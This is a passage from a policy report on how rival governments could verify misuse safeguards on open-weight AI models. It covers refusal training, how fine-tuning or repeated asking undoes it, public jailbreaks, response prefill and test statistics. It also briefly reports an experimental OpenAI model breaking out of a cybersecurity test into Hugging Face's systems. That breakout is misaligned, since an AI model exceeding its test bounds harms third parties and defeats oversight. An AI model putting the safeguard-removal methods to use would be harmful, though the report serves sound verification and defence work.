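# What rival states can verify about each other's misuse safeguards on open AI models

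## Open models, their safeguards and why rival governments want to check them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change. The download is mainly a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, researchers writing in The Wire China in 2026, give as examples DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 from China and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 from the United States. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet on the developer's terms.

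The press often calls open-weight models "open source". Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that this usage is loose, because the developers don't usually release the training data or the code. A government that downloads a rival's model therefore has the finished product but very little record of how the rival made it.

These models are widely used, and many of the most popular are Chinese. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers rent access to models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. Loke and Casper report that Chinese companies account for 41 percent of the models people download from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for distributing open models, even though China blocks the site.

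A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping people do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began discussing how to keep powerful models out of the hands of criminals and terrorists. If the talks ever produce a promise about the safeguards on open models, each side will have to gather and weigh evidence on whether the other is keeping it, which arms-control specialists call verification.

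### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can limit misuse of a model in three ways. It can select the training data, train the model to decline harmful requests, and filter inputs and outputs when it hosts the model as a service. Someone who downloads the weights gets a model shaped by the first two safeguards, but without the developer's filters.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Present in a downloaded copy? | How a user gets past it |
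|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | In what the model never learned | Yes | Supply the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Yes, until someone alters the weights | Retrain the model to comply, or find a prompt that works |
| System-level safeguards | On the host's computers | No | Run the model privately |

System-level safeguards are the filters and monitors that run around a hosted model. One program may scan each request for signs that the user is preparing an attack, another may scan the answer, and the company can ban a customer who keeps trying. These safeguards all depend on the company controlling access to the model. In its July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans among the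 measures that a developer can no longer apply universally once the weights are public. A cloud company that hosts an open model may still add its own filters, but a user can avoid them by running the same weights elsewhere.

The developer also loses the ability to fix its mistakes. If someone finds a new way to trick a hosted model, the company can patch the filter the same day or withdraw the model. It cannot patch or withdraw copies on other people's machines, which is why AISI calls the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

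Refusal training does come with the download, because it is stored in the weights. It is still easy to undo, and the order in which a developer builds a model helps explain why. The model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict an enormous body of text and in the process picks up languages, chemistry, programming and a good deal about how computer systems fail. Refusal training comes afterwards and is much smaller. The developer shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights until refusing becomes the likely reply.

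This second stage changes what the model does with its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place. A model that declines to explain how to break into a server usually still has the knowledge needed to explain it. Anyone with the weights can use the same technique to undo the refusals. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and if the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, the model becomes less likely to refuse. The user doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or hacking, which would be the expensive part. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible with access to the weights", though the effort required for different models and methods has to be measured.

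With pretraining data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training text, so the model never learns it and fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to release. A determined user has to put the knowledge back by training on the missing documents or pasting them into the prompt. That is easy for a user who already has the documents, so filtering mainly hinders those who don't.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can drop papers on enhancing viruses and lose little that ordinary customers want. Knowledge of software flaws is harder to remove because defenders need it as much as attackers do. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, Hall reports, they refused to analyse some of the malicious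 code. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. Because cyber safeguards can block the victims of attacks, developers have honest commercial reasons to make them loose, and a rival government cannot infer bad faith from loose safeguards alone.

Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run code, open files and act on its own. The downloaded file doesn't include a harness, so the downloader supplies one. Two people with identical weights may therefore have tools of very different power, and neither the developer nor a foreign tester can know in advance what harnesses others will build.

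### Misuse by third parties and misuse by the rival state

Officials who talk about "AI misuse" may mean either of two things, and safeguards on a public release are relevant to only one of them.

Misuse by third parties means that a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a lone attacker uses a published model to do harm. The American and Chinese governments both say this worries them. In May 2026, Reuters reported American fears that such groups might use AI to disrupt the financial system. The model at issue was Mythos, a closed system from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump in September that the two countries could "work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Safeguards matter here because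 most third parties can't train a powerful model themselves and depend on what others publish. Anything that makes a published model less helpful to them, or harder to convert to harmful use, reduces the harm they can do.

Even the strongest safeguards on a public release would not limit misuse by the rival state itself. A government whose own companies build a model can ask them for the version from before refusal training and run it on its own computers without filters. It can also commission a model that nobody outside ever sees. Testing the public release would therefore reveal nothing about what the army or the intelligence services do in private.

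States are interested in such uses. Axios reported before the May summit, in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, that both countries are testing what frontier models can do in offensive cyber operations, potentially for use against each other. It also reported that Anthropic had accused Beijing the previous November of using its Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and that the US National Security Agency was already trying out Mythos. Claude is a closed model whose developer monitors its use. If the accusation is right, a state got some way past system-level safeguards on a foreign company's servers, and it would have faced no such obstacle with a model of its own.

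Public statements tend to conflate a rival government's own use of AI in attacks with criminals' misuse of its country's open models. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks, spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The reported remark does not specify whether the attackers were Chinese agencies or criminals anywhere in the world who had downloaded a Chinese model. An official checking a promise about safeguards has to distinguish the two. Evidence that a foreign ministry's hackers used AI does not show that its country's open models lack the promised safeguards, and the hackers may still use AI for attacks even if those models pass testing.

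### How far open models trail closed ones

The urgency of third-party misuse depends on what people can do with the models they can download. In July 2026, in its first public estimate for cyber tasks, UK AISI reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests, it had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

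The estimate is based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography, that range in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched, at every level of difficulty, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. The other kind of test is a simulated company network, where the model must carry out a whole attack on its own. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model just under seven months older, while V4-Pro fell short of a weaker closed model released seven months before it.

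AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. The figure covers only cyber skills and can't be applied to biology. It also doesn't indicate whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

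Price also matters to criminals. One long attack run cost roughly $85 with either of the older closed models in the comparison, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Open models advance quickly enough to complicate diplomacy. The Beijing summit in May and the Shenzhen talks in November were six months apart. By the July estimate, a capability that only closed models have takes about that long to appear in a model that anyone can download for free.

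### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The year's first announcement was also the one most closely related to safeguards. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Lawder reported for Reuters, citing a television interview with Bessent, that the United States and China planned a protocol on best practices to stop "non-state bad actors" from using the strongest models for their own ends. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* summarised the aim as keeping AI models out of such actors' hands. These aims are nearly the same for a closed model but very different for an open-weight one, because nobody can keep a published file away from anyone, and the most a developer can hope for is to make it less useful for harm.

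Neither government published a text of the protocol, and the only public account of it is Bessent's description. The American fact sheet on the summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, but it did not mention a protocol. American media had listed the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors among the topics for the summit, but Loke and Casper note that neither side officially confirmed this.

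Ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) addressed open models in a statement when they met in Chengdu on 23 July. The statement, APEC (2026), encourages members to support open-source models and projects that apply "strong security assurance" during development and use. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that the United States and China were among the 21 economies that backed the statement. An APEC forum repeated the sentence on open-source models word for word the next day.

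The ministers' statement gives officials little basis for checking anything. The ministers only "encourage", and they do not define "strong security assurance", which could mean software free of exploitable bugs, protection of users' data, or resistance to misuse. The statement mentions deliberate misuse of AI in a separate paragraph, alongside data breaches and online scams. Wei Sun, an analyst quoted by The News International, sees the wording as an opening for governments that are wary of open models but keen to test and verify them. That may be right, though the statement contains no test.

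The September state visit produced more formal arrangements. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly beforehand, in what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that involve national security. After the summit, both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. Their published versions are similar but use different names for the technology. The White House passage, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue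 and channel but uses "AI", although the White House had announced that both leaders agreed to the new term.

What counts as an incident is still open. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet doesn't define the term, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel might one day be used to report that somebody had used an open model in an attack, but the report would come after the attack and rest on the caller's word.

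That week, a proposal for verification came from outside the two governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. Roytburg pairs this proposal with Trump's post about the technology the following morning: "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

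The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Examining published models could not confirm that either state was keeping this promise, because it concerns what states do with their own systems.

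None of these public texts contains a way to verify a misuse safeguard. They specify no test, threshold or testing body, and the only mention of open models in their passages on AI is one sentence from APEC. An official who wants to know whether a rival's safeguards are real has to start by examining the models.

### Testing without consent

Most arms control begins with the problem of access, because the missiles or laboratories are on the other side's territory. With an open-weight model, the other side has already released the weights, so researchers anywhere can inspect the model and check it against a standard. Loke and Casper argue that this requires neither "blind trust" nor special infrastructure shared between the countries.

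Governments already check open models from rival countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has examined DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. In July, UK AISI tested two Chinese models without using the developers' servers, so neither company could have given the testers a specially well-behaved version.

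The openness that lets a government test a rival's safeguards without asking also lets any user get around or remove them. In those July tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro now and then refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without changing the weights. Someone willing to fine-tune the model can go further, then publish the altered copy for others to download. A test on the day of release is therefore good evidence about the file the developer published, but much weaker evidence about the copies people will be running a month later.

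## Turning a promise about safeguards into a claim that can be tested

An official who has tested a rival's model still needs a promise precise enough to compare the results with. Suppose the United States and China had each declared that "our open models have adequate safeguards". *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports how often four American open-weight models complied with harmful requests when nothing in the prompt nudged them to. The rate was 10.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, 15.7 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B, 22.4 percent for Gemma-4-31B and 33.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. An official in Beijing could call all four inadequate. An official in Washington could answer that 10 percent is good for an open model and that the others are no worse than their competitors. Both would accept the figures but disagree about whether the United States had kept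 its promise, because the declaration didn't define "adequate".

Existing promises have the same problem. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI Safety Commitments that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed, with wording similar to the pledges developers made around the 2024 Seoul summit. The commitments include red-teaming models for severe threats, which means trying to make the models fail as an adversary would. Because the wording doesn't specify how much red-teaming is required, an afternoon would satisfy it as well as six months.

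The remedy is to promise something the other side can check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued for "verifiable claims", statements about AI systems that outsiders can assess. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, applies this idea to the two governments. It examines how AI governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways to verify them. It also warns that arrangements both countries would accept still need research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

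To make a promise about an open model's safeguard testable, negotiators have to specify which requests or skills the promise covers, what counts as a failure, how hard the tester may try, and what number separates a pass from a breach.

### Six candidate commitments

The two governments have not agreed to anything this specific, so the six commitments below are only candidates. Negotiators would have to fill in a list or a number wherever the word "stated" appears. "Tampering" means any change to a model's weights or internal activity, including fine-tuning, that weakens its safeguards.

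| Commitment | What an inspector would observe | Where the evidence lies | Must the rival cooperate? | What a breach looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The released model refuses a stated class of requests | Replies to test requests | The published weights | No | More harmful answers than the stated limit allows |
| 2. Its refusals survive tampering up to a stated effort | Replies after the inspector has tried to remove the refusals | The published weights | No | A method that removes the refusals for less than the stated effort and leaves the model useful |
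| 3. The model lacks stated dangerous knowledge or abilities | Results on tests of that knowledge, after a serious attempt to bring it out | The published weights | No | The model supplies the knowledge or completes the task |
| 4. The developer filtered its training data and ran stated tests before release | Training data, filtering software and test records | The developer's computers and staff | Yes | Dangerous documents left in the data, or tests that the developer skipped or invented |
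| 5. Developers do not openly release models above a stated capability threshold | Which models people can download, and how those models score | Public download sites and the weights | No | A downloadable model that scores above the threshold |
| 6. Hosting sites under the state's jurisdiction remove copies whose safeguards somebody has stripped | Whether reported copies stay online | The sites' public pages and removal records | Partly | A reported copy still available after the deadline |

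An inspector can test the commitments on refusals, tampering and dangerous knowledge using only the published file and enough computing power. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this kind of checking unilateral, citing satellite imagery and intelligence operations as examples. They doubt that unilateral methods can verify rules about what happens inside a rival's data centres, because most of the computation is invisible from outside.

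The commitment on data filtering and earlier tests concerns events before release, so the developer has most of the evidence. The developer could publish a report, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and checks that a country's declarations are both "correct" and "complete". A developer's declaration would be correct but incomplete if it included ten genuine test reports but left out an eleventh in which the model gave good advice on growing a pathogen.

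People on both sides distrust developers' own accounts. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong complains that when an American model such as Mythos receives a safety certificate, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer assessed it alone or with other institutions.

Checking the release-threshold commitment means establishing whether a model was released and whether it is above the threshold. The release is easy to establish, because nobody can publish a model to the world in secret. Harack and colleagues list publishing a model among the acts that need no verification regime. Whether the model is above the threshold depends on its abilities, and the test results depend on how much effort the testers put into bringing those abilities out.

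The takedown commitment applies only within a government's own jurisdiction. If a stripped copy of a Chinese model appeared on Hugging Face, an American company, the United States would be responsible for removing it, so the United States would do much of the cleanup after Chinese releases. Loke and Casper observed in The Wire China that copies also spread through channels that often nobody can monitor. A state could therefore keep this promise fully while copies kept circulating.

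### Showing a claim false and showing it true

The strictest refusal commitment is that the model refuses every request in the stated class. One harmful answer refutes it, provided the inspector can reproduce the answer and both sides agree that the request belongs to the class. The inspector cannot prove the commitment by collecting refusals, because it covers every request anyone could write, in any language and with any preamble, and the inspector can try only some of them.

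The commitments on tampering and dangerous knowledge are both easier to disprove than to prove. A single cheap recipe for removing the refusals shows that the model falls short of the promised resistance, but if fifty recipes fail, a fifty-first might still work. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, and they note that detonating a nuclear weapon is the established way to prove that you have them. Showing that it lacks a capability may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds.

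The positions are reversed for the part of the commitment that covers earlier tests. The developer can support its claim that it ran a particular test by producing the logs, while an inspector who suspects the test never took place has to prove that it didn't happen. The claim to have filtered out the dangerous documents is harder for the developer to support, because it covers every document in an enormous collection.

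A promise of total refusal is the easiest for an inspector to refute, but it would be useless for most kinds of request. All four American models above complied with at least a tenth of the harmful requests, so a promise to refuse that whole set would have been false when it was signed. Negotiators could require total refusal for a short list of the most dangerous requests and set a maximum compliance rate for everything else.

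The states would need to set a promised refusal rate for each category of harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often a range of models declined requests in 14 such categories. Pooled across the models, the rate was about 95 percent for violent crimes but only 47 percent for specialised advice, which covers areas such as medicine and law. If a promise specified only an average, a developer could meet it with near-perfect refusals on violent crime while doing much worse on the category the other government cares about.

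If a rival promises to keep its model's rate of harmful answers below a stated level, a single harmful answer does not refute the promise and may even support it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a tester who sends 520 requests to find out whether a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A model with the 1 percent rate would give about five harmful answers, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate.

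### Missed violations and false alarms

An inspector who judges a rate from a sample can pass a party that cheats (a missed violation) or accuse one that complies (a false alarm). For a given amount of testing, reducing the risk of one mistake usually increases the risk of the other. For example, an inspector who declares a violation at the first harmful answer will miss few cheats but will accuse many honest developers.

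A test that is known to miss violations weakens a limit even before anyone cheats. Harack and colleagues design their proposals for a "covert adversary", a party that follows the rules only to the extent that it might get caught breaking them. If such a government knows that its rival's test would miss a model at twice the permitted rate, it will treat that higher rate as the limit. False alarms also do harm, because a government publicly accused over a model it believes to be compliant has less reason to keep complying, and its rival's next accusation will be less credible.

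Some errors come from how testers grade replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming studies and found six approaches to deciding what counts as harmful, from human annotators to existing safety classifiers. A crude method, which the paper reproduces from earlier work, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never" and "is not". Complete instructions for breaking into a server would count as a refusal if they mentioned that a port is not open. An inspector who used this method would miss violations, while an over-sensitive classifier would produce false alarms. Two governments using different methods could get different results from identical replies, so the commitment has to include the grading rule.

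Test results also depend on how testers run the model. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network, the "experts", process each piece of text. A host can save computing power by using fewer experts, and *SafeStart* (2026) describes a loss of safety when hosts do this. Even without that change, in the paper's tests, rerunning the same models on the same 472 harmful requests in a different order changed the share of harmful replies by up to 2.75 percentage points (13 requests). If the agreed limit falls within that range, the same model file can pass one run and fail the next. The commitment should therefore specify the settings and require several runs.

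### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability *p*, and an inspector sends *n* requests that are independent of one another. The chance that the model refuses all of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean sheet would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have produced a clean sheet less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95 percent upper bound:

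*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is 9.5 percent for 30 refusals out of 30 and 1.0 percent for 300 out of 300. Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons who have had no disasters in *n* operations to take 3/*n* as the maximum risk, so a hundred operations without a disaster are compatible with a 3 percent chance of one.

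| Requests, all refused | 95% upper bound on the compliance rate | Chance of a clean sheet if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a clean sheet if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost nil | 5% |

Testing for a harm rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many requests. A limit of 1 percent might do for ordinary harms and takes relatively few requests to test, but catastrophic harms call for much lower limits and so many more requests. Kaur calculates what it would take to satisfy someone who starts from even odds and considers a missed danger a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. To distinguish a model with a harm rate of 1 percent from one with half that rate, this person needs 915 requests without a harmful answer. For a harm rate of 0.01 percent, the number is 92,097. Most public test sets are far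 smaller. AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520 prompts, and a model that gives no harmful answers to them has an upper bound of 0.57 percent on its harm rate.

Requiring zero harmful answers is also a harsh standard for an honest rival. Suppose a state promises that its model will comply with at most 1 percent of requests in the class, and an inspector tests 300 requests. Zero harmful answers would confirm the promise at the 95 percent confidence level. To conclude with the same confidence that the state broke its promise, the inspector would need at least seven, because a model exactly at the limit produces seven or more about 3 percent of the time and six or more about 8 percent of the time. One to six harmful answers would be inconclusive. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the promised limit, would give zero harmful answers only 22 percent of the time, and nearly all its other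 results would be inconclusive.

More requests would help a state that is keeping its promise. With 3,000, the inspector could allow up to 20 harmful answers and still confirm the promise, and the model that answers harmfully 0.5 percent of the time would pass about nine times in ten. Sending a few thousand requests to a downloaded model is far less trouble than a diplomatic dispute, so a government has no good reason to settle for 300.

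### Misusers do not choose their requests at random

All of these calculations make the model look safer than the tests justify, first because the requests in a test set are rarely independent. Testers often write a few dozen templates and paraphrase each one many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard correction. With 25 paraphrases per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 300 requests provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 1 percent to roughly 3 percent.

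Misusers can also try again, as AISI's testers did with V4-Pro. If a model gives a harmful answer on 1 percent of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. The inspector uses the same formula, so the number of refusals that would reassure an official is also the number of attempts a misuser would probably need to get a harmful answer.

Random sampling fails most badly when a weakness is narrow. Suppose one in every 10,000 ways of phrasing a request is a jailbreak, meaning that it reliably gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. An inspector who draws 300 phrasings at random has a 3 percent chance of finding it. A misuser who has read about it on a forum will use it every time and succeed. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test result limits the harm rate for the kind of requests tested but, without a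 further assumption, sets no limit for the requests people really send.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Its method estimates the probability that the model will produce the harmful behaviour in response to each test request, even if that probability is tiny. The risk tends to come from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and the researchers found that the highest value grows predictably as the number of requests increases, which let them extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of users. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn an official that a test with no failures is misleading, but not to decide whether a rival has exceeded a 1 percent limit. The method also extrapolates only to requests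 similar to those tested, and an attacker may invent a new kind.

The alternative is to have the inspector search for weaknesses as a misuser would, using experts who adjust each request based on the last reply. Kaur warns against counting each message as a separate trial. A hundred connected requests from one expert make up a single trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different person. One such campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it distinguishes well between unsafe and acceptable models. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, a success would raise the odds that the model is unsafe by only 6 percent.

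If skilled attackers can break every open model, including those from the inspector's own country, both sides will break a refusal commitment that promises no jailbreak will work, and finding a jailbreak would be almost no evidence of bad faith. A more useful commitment would set a maximum compliance rate on an agreed pool of requests and require the model to resist a stated number of expert campaigns of a stated length. The inspector would then need to know how often those campaigns catch a violator and how often they wrongly condemn an acceptable model. To measure how often they catch a violator, testers can train an open model to break the promise and see whether experts who don't know about the change find the weakness. Kaur thinks the rate of wrongful condemnation is harder to measure. The two governments would first have to agree on a model that both consider acceptable.

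## Testing whether the released model refuses harmful requests

The Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. By 8 July, US government testers had examined it on their own servers, without using Z.ai's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measures both what the model can do and what it refuses to do. Its safeguard tests roughly follow the procedure an official would need to check the first candidate commitment, that a released model refuses a stated class of requests. China had made no such commitment about GLM-5.2, but the test results indicate that the model would have met some versions of it and failed to meet others.

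### Running the right file correctly

The inspector first downloads the model and records a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Two governments with matching hashes know that they have the same weights. The model's name isn't enough to establish this, because developers update models without renaming them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has at least two versions, 0424 and 0813, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the later one substantially safer. A government that tested the April version could accuse its rival of a fault that the August version doesn't have.

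Running a rival's model could expose the tester's computer to malicious code. When the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, the weights came in a file format with no known flaw that would let someone hide a program in the file. But the user had to turn on a setting that lets Python code from the model's repository run on their machine. HiddenLayer saw nothing overtly malicious in that code, but warned that this could change at any time and might not be true of modified copies. A government tester should read the code before running it and keep the machine off any important network.

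Whoever runs the model also chooses its numerical precision, which is how finely each weight is stored. GLM-5.2 comes in a 16-bit version and an 8-bit version with rounded weights, which needs about half the memory and behaves slightly differently. CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to its customers. That was sensible for describing the product, but a criminal can download either version, so a promise about the model should cover every version the developer publishes.

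The tester also has to choose settings, such as how randomly the model picks each word and how long it may reason before answering. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends. Even leaving out a short Z.ai prompt about answer format lowered scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10 percent. On its download page for the next model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai lists three levels of reasoning effort and tells anyone reproducing its published scores to keep the highest. A tester who picked the lowest to save money would understate what the model can do.

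The tester checks that the installation works by rerunning some of the developer's published tests and comparing the scores. CAISI did this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and reproduced Z.ai's results. This rules out most setup errors and shows that rounding the weights did little damage to the model's performance in science and mathematics.

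Reproducing the developer's exam scores doesn't show that rounding left the model's refusals unchanged, because a change in how a model runs could weaken its refusals without affecting those scores. Reproducing the developer's refusal scores too would be the obvious check, but Z.ai hadn't published any for GLM-5.2. Negotiators could easily fix this by requiring each developer to publish its model's results on a small public set of harmful requests. A foreign tester who got the same results would know that their setup was sound for testing refusals.

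An evaluator can also reproduce a developer's scores without accepting the developer's account of the model. CAISI (2026) matched DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Yet on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and some were not public. An inspector checking refusals should do the same, since anyone who picks the requests after seeing the results can make almost any model look good or bad.

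### Direct requests

Once the model is running properly, the tester sends it harmful requests in plain words. CAISI's cyber set has 30 single-message requests, which cover planning attacks, writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading common defences. Every request has a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks are equally useful to defenders and a refusal would otherwise be hard to score. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

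Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies, but not for much more. If a model gave harmful answers to three of the 30, or 10 percent, its true rate on requests of that kind could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent. CAISI got the broad description of the model it wanted, but an official enforcing a 1 percent limit would need the larger samples worked out in the previous section.

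The biology results were less favourable. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI states that this test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that gave long but scientifically wrong answers would do badly even though those answers would not help anyone. The test therefore does not measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has a draft guide to evaluating uplift open for comment until February 2027. A promise that a model will refuse harmful requests is much easier to check than a promise about uplift, but it is less directly related to the harm that governments care about.

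### Public jailbreaks

The next step is to repeat the same requests with jailbreaks that anyone can find online. CAISI tested 30 of these and reported the result for whichever was most effective on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious cyber requests.

As a second measure, the testers listed the details a useful answer to each request would contain and counted how many appeared in the reply. Jailbreaks often lowered this count for GLM-5.2. For example, a jailbreak may wrap the request in a long piece of fiction, and the model may play along without providing anything an attacker could use. A tester who checked only whether the model refused would have recorded such a reply as a success for the attacker.

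Reporting only the best of 30 jailbreaks can overstate or understate the danger. It can overstate it through luck. Suppose the jailbreaks had no effect and the model gave harmful answers to 5 percent of requests with or without them. If each jailbreak were tried on 30 requests, there would still be about an 85 percent chance that the best one appeared to work on at least 13 percent of them. Evaluators can avoid this error by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI did this in a different part of the assessment, which tested hijacking. In hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email or document to turn a model against its user.

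The same method can also understate the danger, because an attacker can try several jailbreaks. If ten jailbreaks each worked on a different tenth of the requests, the best would score only 10 percent, but someone who tried all ten would get every answer. The share of requests that at least one jailbreak gets the model to answer is therefore more relevant to a promise about misuse. A government that adopts this figure must allow for lucky successes, which become more likely with more attempts.

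Old jailbreaks are worth trying first. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Either DeepSeek hadn't updated the safeguard or the update had missed a weakness that was already public. A developer could have caught this in an afternoon, so if there were a promise to test for known jailbreaks, this failure would be far better evidence of negligence than the success of an ingenious new attack.

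The FAR.AI work also describes an attack that takes about 150 minutes of a person's time and uses "response prefill", in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. A company that hosts a model can choose not to offer prefill, but anyone who runs the weights can always use it. A test of a downloaded model that sends only ordinary user messages therefore omits one of the easiest attacks.

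### Tasks carried out with tools

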